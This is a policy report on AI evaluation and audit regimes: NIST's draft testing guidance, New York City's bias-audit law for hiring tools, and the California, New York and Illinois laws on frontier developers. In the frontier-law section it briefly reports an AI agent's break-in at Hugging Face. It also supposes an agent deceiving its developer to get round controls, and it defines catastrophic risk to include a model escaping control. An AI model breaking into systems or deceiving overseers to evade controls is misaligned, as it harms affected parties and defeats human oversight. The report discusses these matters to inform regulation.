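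*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) says that evaluators should first document what they want to measure and how they will use the result. They should also record whether the benchmark measures this directly or is only a proxy. For example, the screening tool's vendor might choose a language model because it scored well on a reading comprehension benchmark, but that score would be only indirect evidence that the model reads CVs well.

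Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses many of the practices one by one. Evaluators should document test settings, track results and quantify uncertainty. The draft suggests they consider publishing results for individual questions as well as the average, and describes releasing transcripts, the full records of what the model received and produced, as an emerging practice. Results for individual questions are especially useful to a second laboratory. If one team reports 71% and another 74%, they can find the questions where they differ and see whether the cause is chance, a software fault or a disagreement about the right answer.

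The fullest list of what to keep is in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for third-party evaluators that builds on the NIST draft. The network's ten members include the UK, the EU and the US. It recommends that evaluators keep:

- the model's full inputs and outputs, and those of any second model that graded the answers;
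- the version of the model and the company that served it;
- the exact version of the test code;
- the prompt templates, scoring method and model settings;
- a label showing whether each run was for debugging, development or the final result.

The company that served the model matters because two providers can offer the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance if one has compressed it to save computing power. Answers can also vary even when the evaluator sets temperature, the main control on randomness, to zero, because the provider processes many customers' requests together. A second laboratory that knew only the model's name might get a different score and be unable to find out why.

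Evaluators often improve a model's score by adjusting its instructions, but the network warns against doing this on the questions used for the final result. Suppose the vendor tries 50 sets of instructions on the same 1,000 CVs, and the model's long-run accuracy is 80% with each set. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 50 would score about 83% by luck. The network suggests exploring with two to five items, tuning on 70–80% of the rest and saving 20–30% for the final test. These shares are a rule of thumb, since the number of items matters more. Evaluators should also record the settings they tried and discarded, so that readers can judge whether the final test was fair.

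All this costs money, and the network concedes it does not know which items an evaluator with few resources should prioritize. Its guide also does not cover how to interpret results or the problems specific to testing AI agents.

### One run or several

The Princeton University researchers' main criticism of AI 800-2 is that it concentrates on capability and treats repeated runs as optional. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents, running each task five times, and found that the same agent often succeeded on one run and failed on the next. Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only marginally. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and newer models may do better, but their criticism of AI 800-2's method doesn't depend on which models are tested.

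Two screening tools could each agree with experienced recruiters on 70% of 100 CVs but differ in how consistent their answers are. Tool A gets the same 30 CVs wrong every time, while Tool B has a 70% chance of being right each time it reads a CV. Over five runs, Tool A's answer for each CV never changes, but Tool B gives five matching answers for only about 17% of the CVs (0.7^5 + 0.3^5).

A second laboratory repeating the test on Tool A would get exactly 70%. With Tool B, two laboratories' results could differ by up to about 13 percentage points through chance alone. The first laboratory can't know from a single run which kind of tool it has, so it can't tell the second how large a difference to expect. The researchers are therefore right to want repeated runs as a basic requirement, at least where someone intends to reproduce the result.

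NIST addresses statistics in a separate document, AI 800-3, which recommends that evaluators state the statistical model behind their uncertainty estimates. NIST tried one family of statistical models, generalised linear mixed models, on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. In many cases, the mixed models estimated uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

### A testing standard, and other drafts

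Most of NIST's new guidance on testing and documentation was unfinished when its last known comment period closed in October 2026.

| Document | What it would have people record | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2, on benchmark tests | Objectives, settings, uncertainty and, ideally, results for each question | Draft of January 2026; comments closed on 31 March |
| Standard on testing and evaluation | What they could and could not measure, how certain and general the results are, and the reasons for their choices | Outline of 2025, with no full draft by 30 July 2026 |
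| AI 300-1, on public documentation | Facts about a model or dataset, in set templates | Draft of July 2026; comments closed on 16 September |
| AI 200-2, on designing assessments | Test data linked to what the organisation wants to know | Draft of August 2026; comments closed on 6 October |

The proposed testing standard is the furthest from completion. It is a "zero draft", NIST's term for a text that it writes with public input and then hands to a standards body. A US committee would have to propose it to ISO/IEC, whose members could change or reject it. NIST intends the standard to cover concepts, governance, the independence of assessors and the reporting of results, but not to prescribe particular tests, because methods are changing too fast. Two auditors following the finished standard could therefore choose different measures of fairness, though their reports should explain the choice.

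AI 300-1 is stricter in one respect, because it contains requirements that an outsider can check. It is voluntary, but an organisation can validly claim to conform to it only by meeting every "shall" requirement, as Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) explain in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*. The draft covers models and datasets but not whole systems, for which they consider documentation practices less mature. The supplier could use it to document the language model, and the vendor could use it to document its test CVs. Neither document would describe the screening tool itself, with its CV reader, its instructions to the model and its cut-off score.

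AI 200-2 is for organisations that need to design their own assessment. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for building a set of tests around an organisation's objectives. Corporate Compliance Insights argues that a company should ask whether it learned what it needed to know from the evaluation, not whether the system "passed TEVV".

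NIST has also begun testing some models itself. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the programme, AITE, uses hidden test data and will start with models that process both images and text. Hiding the data protects the test but prevents an outside laboratory from repeating it with the same questions.

NIST is also revising the 2023 framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. It had previously planned a formal review by 2028. In July 2025 the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. The part of Govern on workforce diversity is an obvious candidate for removal. The effect on Measure is harder to predict, since testing whether a tool treats women and men alike concerns discrimination as well as diversity. Until NIST publishes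 the new text, a buyer whose supplier claims to follow the framework should ask which version the supplier means.

### How voluntary guidance gains force

In March 2024 another Commerce Department agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), published its *AI Accountability Policy Report*. The report recommended that the federal government require independent audits and regulatory inspections of high-risk AI systems and classes of model, as needed. It had no legal force, and Congress has not enacted a general audit requirement. The Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, instead gave NIST tasks under its Action Plan that include supporting the science of AI evaluation and publishing guidelines for federal agencies' own evaluations of AI systems (NIST, 2026).

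Those guidelines could matter a great deal because they can show federal agencies how to do testing they already have to do. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before they use it. The term covers AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. An agency that can't see a vendor's model or data must test the system another way, such as by sending it queries and studying its outputs. A federal agency that used the screening tool on job applicants would probably have to do this.

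NIST also has a direct role in purchasing through CAISI, which has signed a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency. Under the memorandum, CAISI is to support the evaluation of AI during procurement for USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to AI models. Vendors that want the government's business have good reason to prepare for the tests, although the memorandum doesn't bind them.

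Contracts can bind the vendor itself. M-25-22, a companion memorandum on buying AI, directs agencies to secure terms that let them keep testing and monitoring a system after purchase. A private employer could ask for the same terms. If its contract required the vendor to keep the model version, settings and results for each CV, a missing record would be a breach. A clause that only required the vendor to "follow the NIST AI Risk Management Framework" would be much harder to enforce, because the vendor can choose which parts to apply.

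State law can make following the guidance part of a legal defence. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids companies to develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company has a defence if it finds a violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile, a July 2024 supplement to the framework, or with another recognised framework. Because the law refers to the profile's most recent version, NIST could change what the defence requires by revising the profile. The defence gives companies a reason to keep good records of their reviews, but it doesn't require an outside auditor.

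## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

Under New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer may need to have an outside auditor test a screening tool before using it, whereas the EU will leave the assessment to the vendor. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) identifies New York City as the first jurisdiction to make bias audits of commercial hiring software compulsory. Employers must publish the results, so researchers have been able to study how the law works in practice.

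### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, ranking, category or recommendation, but only if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in screening job applicants or candidates for promotion. DCWP's rules narrow this phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

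Coverage therefore depends on both the software and how the employer uses it. A Manhattan retailer that invites everyone who scores above 60 to interview relies on the score alone, so it needs an audit. A competitor that gives the score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight can use the same tool without an audit. Each employer decides whether its own use requires an audit, and applicants can't check that decision.

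The duties fall on employers and employment agencies, not on vendors. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) attributes this mainly to the limits of the city's jurisdiction, since many vendors operate elsewhere.

### The audit, the summary and the notice

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer hires the auditor or asks the vendor to arrange the audit. The auditor must never have been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. During the audit, the auditor may not work for the employer or vendor or hold a significant financial interest in either. The auditor doesn't need a licence or accreditation.

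The audit must compare results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Asian women and white men. It need not cover age or disability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the rules leave auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, each group's size and results, and the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will be used and what it will assess. This notice can appear on the website or in the job advertisement. It must explain how to request an alternative selection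 process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

### Calculating the impact ratio

The main figure in the summary is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply to the retailer, and the tool passes 120 of the men (30%) and 66 of the women (22%). The impact ratio for women is 0.22 / 0.30 = 0.73.

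US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal discrimination law, calls this four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio on either side of 0.8 doesn't settle whether there was unlawful discrimination. In the retailer's case, six more successful women would have raised the ratio to 0.80. The ratio's 95% confidence interval, calculated in the same way as for the vendor's test under the EU AI Act, runs from 0.57 to 0.95. The city's law doesn't require the auditor to report this interval.

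Local Law 144 has no pass mark either. The retailer could publish its 0.73 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might be breaking the discrimination laws that other agencies enforce.

### What a second auditor could reproduce

A second auditor could find errors by repeating the arithmetic from the published counts. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed 116 audits from 44 published reports. In some tables, the selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the official formula because no group can have a higher rate than the most selected one.

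The worked example in DCWP's rules contains an inconsistency. In the table by race, the tool selects 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants, for a ratio of 0.97. The table by race and sex shows 172 of 395, which would make the ratio 0.84. The 13 extra applicants in the first table can't explain its 32 extra selections. The totals in a third table, by sex alone, match the lower figures. In a real audit, someone would need the applicants' records to be sure which table was right.

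Those records stay with the employer, the vendor and the first auditor, and the law gives a second auditor no right to see them. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the first auditor left out some applicants or put them in the wrong group. Employers don't have to publish the tool's version number, so an outsider may not know which version the auditor tested. Gerchick and colleagues also found new audits posted at the same web address as the old ones, so the first result may disappear.

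### Choices that change the ratio

A second auditor with all the records could still get a different ratio by making different choices about what to count. The table shows some of these choices applied to the retailer.

| What the auditor counts | Men | Women | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The year's applicants who scored above the retailer's threshold | 120 of 400 | 66 of 300 | 0.73 |
| The year's applicants who scored above the median | 205 of 400 | 145 of 300 | 0.94 |
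| Only the first six months, at the retailer's threshold | 60 of 200 | 45 of 150 | 1.00 |
| The year's applicants, combined with those of a larger employer | 720 of 2,400 | 646 of 2,300 | 0.94 |

For tools that score people, the rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. An auditor could reasonably use this method for the retailer's screening tool. But the retailer invites only about a quarter of its applicants, and the gap between men and women is much wider near the score needed for an invitation than at the median.

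The rules don't set how many months of data an audit must cover. In the example, the tool passed women and men equally until June, then passed only 21 of the next 150 women, perhaps because the vendor had changed the language model. Gerchick and colleagues found that some audits from 2024 appeared to use data from the same period as the previous year's audit.

**Combined data.** An auditor may combine data from several employers, but an employer that has already used the tool can rely on the audit only if it contributes its own data. The retailer's 300 women then have little effect on the total. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's example because it appears to merge different jobs and employers, whereas existing employment standards consider adverse impact job by job. Gerchick and colleagues say that audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably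 included results from the same analyses, so readers couldn't tell how the tools worked at each company.

If there are too few real applicants for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, as happened in 16% of the reports. Some of these audits used randomly generated applicant scores, which tend to show equal treatment no matter how the real tool behaves.

**Missing records.** Most of the audits (83%) lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change a group's selection rate. If a group has *n* known applicants, *s* of whom the tool selected, and *x* further applicants are of unknown sex or race, the group's rate could be anywhere from *s*/(*n* + *x*) to (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). Suppose another 100 people of unknown sex applied to the retailer. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's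 rate would fall to 66/400, or 0.55 times the men's. If the tool selected them all, it would rise to 166/400, or 1.38 times the men's.

The researchers acknowledge that these are extreme cases. On this assumption, 70% of the published ratios they could test might really be below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the others.

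### How many employers published audits

Wright and colleagues recruited 155 students at Cornell University to look for audits as a job applicant might. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching the websites of 391 employers, and checked LinkedIn and Indeed. The researchers then checked the findings and contacted the employers, which left them with 18 audit reports (5% of employers) and 13 notices to applicants (3%). Only 11 employers had published both.

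The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. They may not have used such tools, may have decided that their tools were exempt, or may have sent notices by email. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't distinguish an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The sample was largely companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results are less informative about shops and restaurants.

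The published results were mostly favourable, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But audit providers told Groves, Metcalf and colleagues that many, and perhaps most, tools on the market had ratios below 0.8. Several said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it, which would make the published audits a biased sample.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Auditors described great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors, and the interviewees disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The researchers concluded that the law had "failed to create an effective auditing regime". Sixteen interviews can't establish how common unpublished audits are, and auditors have a commercial interest in stricter rules.

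Gerchick and colleagues' later, larger collection was less uniformly favourable, and 53% of its audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons involving race. The retailer's 0.73 for women would have been the collection's first ratio below 0.8 from a comparison by sex alone.

### How the city enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) relied mainly on complaints and received few. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told a council committee that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill this gap. She described its approach as "education-first".

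In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of the law "ineffective". The comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's information line about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Their firm, DCI Consulting, conducts bias audits under the law.

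DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and the publication of results. In effect, they tested whether the city's checks were reproducible and found that they were not. One likely reason is that DCWP had not followed its formal enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so the two reviewers had no common method.

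DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and review audits more closely. But it declined to look for violations without first receiving a complaint, or to fully investigate those the comptroller had identified. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave DCWP no power to investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt report that the comptroller found it did have that power.

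### Changes in 2026

The department now has more money, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws in a speech around the start of October. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

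More staff should help DCWP handle complaints and review published audits. But to fine an employer that has published no audit, DCWP would still have to show that the employer relied on its tool heavily enough for the law to apply.

### Bad audits or a badly drawn law

This record can be read as evidence that bias audits don't work, because auditors could follow the rules and still combine unrelated jobs or use a median that no employer uses as its threshold. Requiring the same audit from every employer in the city would produce many more impact ratios but wouldn't make them more reliable.

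The other explanation is that the law is narrow in scope and gives employers too much discretion. This better explains the small number of audits, because employers don't audit tools they consider exempt. It also fits the auditors' accounts of clients who kept their results private, since those audits may have worked as measurements. Employers have a good reason to withhold results, because a discrimination case can cost much more than the maximum fine, which Wright and colleagues put at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. If the retailer published its 0.73, it would give rejected women evidence for a lawsuit.

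The second reading is more convincing about why so few audits appeared, and the first about the quality of those that did. But New York's experience doesn't show that a demanding audit would fail, because the city never tried one with guaranteed access to data and a ratio calculated at each employer's own threshold. The law has also changed some behaviour. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in the city. It is unknown whether applicants there are better off, because the law doesn't require audits of human recruiters.

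Gerchick and colleagues want a central public archive of audits, version numbers for the tools and better access for auditors. Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer uses the result, and also suggest a minimum impact ratio. A minimum would strengthen the law, but the city would have to settle the rules on data first. Otherwise, if the minimum were 0.8, the retailer could turn its ratio of 0.73 into a passing one by using the median, choosing the first six months or combining its data with a larger employer's.

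## US state laws on frontier developers

New York City's law applies to employers that use hiring tools. Three states have laws for the companies that train the most capable AI models, and one of those companies might supply the language model inside the screening tool. The state laws concern catastrophes, so they don't require the supplier to find out whether its model treats women and men alike.

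The first state law on frontier developers, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes effect on the same day. From 2028, SB 315 will also require annual independent audits, which no other state does, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

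### Who the laws cover

The three laws share most of their definitions, often word for word. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations. This threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so some models that count as posing systemic risk in the EU fall outside the state laws.

A company that trains a frontier model is a frontier developer. It counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses. Only large developers have to publish safety plans, and the main penalties apply only to them.

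The laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

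### What companies must publish and report

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", its plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The plan must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards, the use of outside evaluators, and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must follow its plan, review it every year, and publish any material change and the justification for it within 30 days.

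When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
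| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company determines, or has reason to believe, that one has occurred | 72 hours after the company has reason to believe that one has occurred |
| Deadline if someone is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general |
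| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Registration with the state | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

The difference in incident deadlines can be larger than it looks because California's reporting period may start later. Suppose logs on 1 March give a company good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, and its investigators confirm this on 20 March. In New York and Illinois, the company would have to report the incident by 4 March. In California, it could argue that it only discovered the incident on 20 March and had until 4 April.

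All three laws define incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. An OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face caused no known injury or billion-dollar loss, so OpenAI would probably have to report a similar event only if the agent had deceived the company to get round its controls and the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, a $1 million penalty is 0.002% of revenue, whereas the EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3%.

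New York's law is somewhat stricter than California's. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in the safety plan, and its new office can write further rules on reporting and publication. The office could use this power to make developers publish their test methods, but the law's wording probably doesn't allow it to require audits. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the office has opened registration and that the attorney general announced an enforcement team on 17 November.

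### What publication makes checkable

In California and New York, outsiders will have to rely mainly on what companies publish. The table lists five claims a developer might make and shows how far outsiders could check each one using that information.

| The developer's claim | What an outsider can check | What remains the developer's word |
|---|---|---|
| It has a safety plan | Whether the plan covers the ten topics, and how it has changed | Whether staff follow it |
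| Its model is below its danger threshold | Whether the published result is below the published threshold | Whether the result is right |
| Outside experts tested the model | Whether the experts confirm this, if they are free to speak | How much the experts could see, unless they or the developer disclose it |
| It manages the risks of using its models internally | What the plan promises | The assessments, which it summarises for the state in confidence |
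| It has had no critical safety incidents | Very little, because incident reports are exempt from public records laws | Almost all of it |

Publishing these claims gives them some legal weight, because all three laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. A developer that invented a test result could face a penalty, but only if someone discovered it, and neither California's law nor New York's gives the state a routine right to inspect the test data or the model.

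California and Illinois forbid developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation of the law. The RAISE Act has no such protection. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, said that regulators and the public learn much of what they know from voluntary disclosures or from employees who speak out, sometimes losing their careers as a result (StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026)).

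Outsiders may not know which companies California's law covers, because developers rarely have to prove how much computing power they used for training. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers that have registered. When California's technology department recommends changes to the law's definitions, it must consider whether outsiders could verify which developers meet them.

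Legislators in both California and New York considered requiring audits. A requirement for independent audits from 2030 was removed from California's SB 53 to reduce opposition, according to the Assembly's committee analysis. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* describes an early version of New York's bill under which auditors would have verified compliance and developers would have sent annual reports to the attorney general. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill's text with wording almost identical to SB 53 (Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025)). New York's final law has no audit requirement. Illinois legislators, by contrast, passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026)).

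### The Illinois audit, step by step

From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days to comply.

The developer chooses the auditor and can keep the same one indefinitely. The auditor doesn't need a licence but must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The developer may pay for the audit, but the fee can't depend on the result. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, though the law leaves open whether large consulting fees from the developer would count as one.

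Audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but nobody has agreed on such standards for frontier AI safety. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the law calls for an audit by a profession that doesn't yet exist. The UK is trying to build that profession before requiring anyone to use it.

The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with Section 10 of the law. Section 10 covers the safety plan, the reports on new models, the summaries of internal risks for the state, and the ban on misleading statements. The state decides which topics the plan must cover, but the developer writes the thresholds, tests and safeguards, and the auditor checks whether the developer followed them. The plan must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards, but the law doesn't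 require any particular standard.

The deadlines for reporting incidents are in Section 15, so the audit does not cover them. An auditor could confirm that the developer followed its own procedure for identifying incidents without checking whether it told the state within 72 hours.

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including full versions of anything it published with redactions. The law doesn't mention access to the model or a right to test it. An auditor could reasonably ask for the logs of a safety test to confirm that it took place, but would find it harder to argue that repeating the test was necessary. The developer may also require the auditor to read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These are sensible precautions for material about biological weapons, but they could leave the auditor with few records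 that a second auditor could check.

The auditor must then write a report stating whether the developer has "substantially complied". If there were material deviations, the report must describe and explain them and include any recommendations. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The lead auditor signs the report, which names the people who worked on the audit, discloses conflicts of interest, and describes the method and the kind of information reviewed.

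The developer receives the report first. Within 30 days, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Officials can ask to see the report, but the developer may still withhold the redacted passages. It must keep the full report while the model is deployed and for five years afterwards, so the attorney general might be able to obtain it in a lawsuit.

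An unfavorable report could give the attorney general evidence that the developer broke its own plan, which is punishable in all three states. It doesn't require the developer to withdraw a model.

### Following a plan and being safe

A developer can pass the Illinois audit while another with a less dangerous model fails, even if both test their models on the same 200 hacking tasks and have equally good safeguards.

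| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in its safety plan | 50% of tasks | 20% of tasks |
| Tasks its model solved | 90 of 200 (45%) | 44 of 200 (22%) |
| What it did | Released the model | Released the model after a manager approved an exception that the plan didn't allow |
| Likely audit finding | Substantially complied | Material deviation |

Company B's model solved half as many tasks, but its report is worse. If developers expect customers and journalists to read only the auditor's conclusion, they have a reason to promise less. Company A's figure of 45% might also be too low because of a flaw in its test. An auditor who checked only whether Company A had followed its plan wouldn't find the flaw unless the plan set a standard for the test.

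Illinois still had good reasons to require this kind of audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Without an agreed standard, an auditor's verdict on whether a model was safe would be largely personal opinion. An auditor can judge more confidently whether a company ran the tests it promised, and whether managers overruled the safety team to meet a release date.

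Publication also puts some pressure on companies with weak plans. Critics can compare Company A's limit with Company B's, and if Company A raises its limit further, it must publicly explain the change. But none of the three laws expressly allows the state to reject a plan because its limits are too lax.

### Licensed verifiers

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that checks AI developers under rules set by the state. The state would approve the verifiers and could remove bad ones, so a developer couldn't simply hire the most agreeable firm it could find. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, three states acted in 2026:

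- Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of IVOs and recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027.
- California's SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for IVOs. A companion measure, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bars unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting AI audits.
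- Illinois requires audits but has no licensing system for the auditors.

The states are far from a working system, as shown by the list from Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised legislators on several of these measures. California is building a supply of verifiers but does not require frontier developers to use them. Illinois requires developers to use auditors but has no system for approving those auditors. California's register could also affect the screening tool, because a firm that audited the tool for bias in California might have to register.

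At the end of October 2026, New York State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill known as the RAISE Act 2.0. Under the bill, state-licensed "frontier examiners" would evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments. The bill would cover companies that had spent more than $1 billion on developing frontier models over three years, even if they had no product or revenue. It would also let the state limit the computing power a developer uses for training when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk.

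Snyder supports the bill because independent experts need enough technical knowledge to challenge a company's claims. He told StateScoop that outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had only a few days and limited access to company information. A licence would show that an examiner was qualified, but other parts of the law would have to give examiners enough time and access.

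### Should verification protect a company in court?

None of the three laws lets a developer use a good audit as a defence when someone harmed by its model sues. Illinois's law expressly preserves people's rights and remedies under other laws. But a state could protect developers verified by an IVO, much as Texas gives companies that follow NIST's guidance a defence against some state claims.

The argument for giving developers some legal protection is that verification is risky for the company that pays for it. An auditor's report may contain the evidence that an injured person needs to win a lawsuit, so a cautious lawyer might advise the developer to commission no more than the law requires. New York City's employers had the same reason to keep their bias audits private. Protection would give developers a reason to volunteer for demanding checks and to speak openly to the people carrying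 them out. Courts would also get an expert's view of whether a developer had taken reasonable care, which a jury may struggle to judge.

The objection is that injured people would lose part of their right to compensation because a private firm, probably paid by the developer, had made a mistake. A verifier's approval would also become more valuable, and developers would look for the verifier that was easiest to satisfy. Transparency Coalition points out that bad work can destroy an auditor, as it destroyed Arthur Andersen, which approved the energy company Enron's accounts. But Arthur Andersen collapsed after Enron's investors had lost their money.

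Whether legal protection is justified depends on what the verifier examined. An Illinois audit would be a poor basis for it, because a developer could pass with a plan that tolerated the danger that later hurt someone. A limited defence would be easier to justify if a licensed verifier had tested the safeguard that failed. Courts could withdraw the defence if the developer had hidden information or changed the model after the test.

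### Federal pre-emption

Federal law can override state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, and Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* identifies the order as a possible source of challenges to New York's law. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration would have to persuade a court to strike the law down or Congress to override it. Congress had not done so by November 2026, when New York was preparing to enforce the RAISE Act and Snyder cited the lack of federal AI policy as a reason for states to go further.

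The main argument for a single federal law is that developers shouldn't have to follow a different set of rules in each state. This argument is fairly weak for the published safety plans, because the three states require nearly the same document. It is stronger for audits, especially if other states adopt their own standards and licences for auditors.

The state laws allow federal rules to replace some or all of their requirements. In California and New York, officials may let developers follow equivalent federal rules on incident reporting instead of the state's. Illinois lets a federal regime replace its whole law, but only if that regime requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires. The federal audits would also have to cover incident reporting, which the Illinois audit does not cover.

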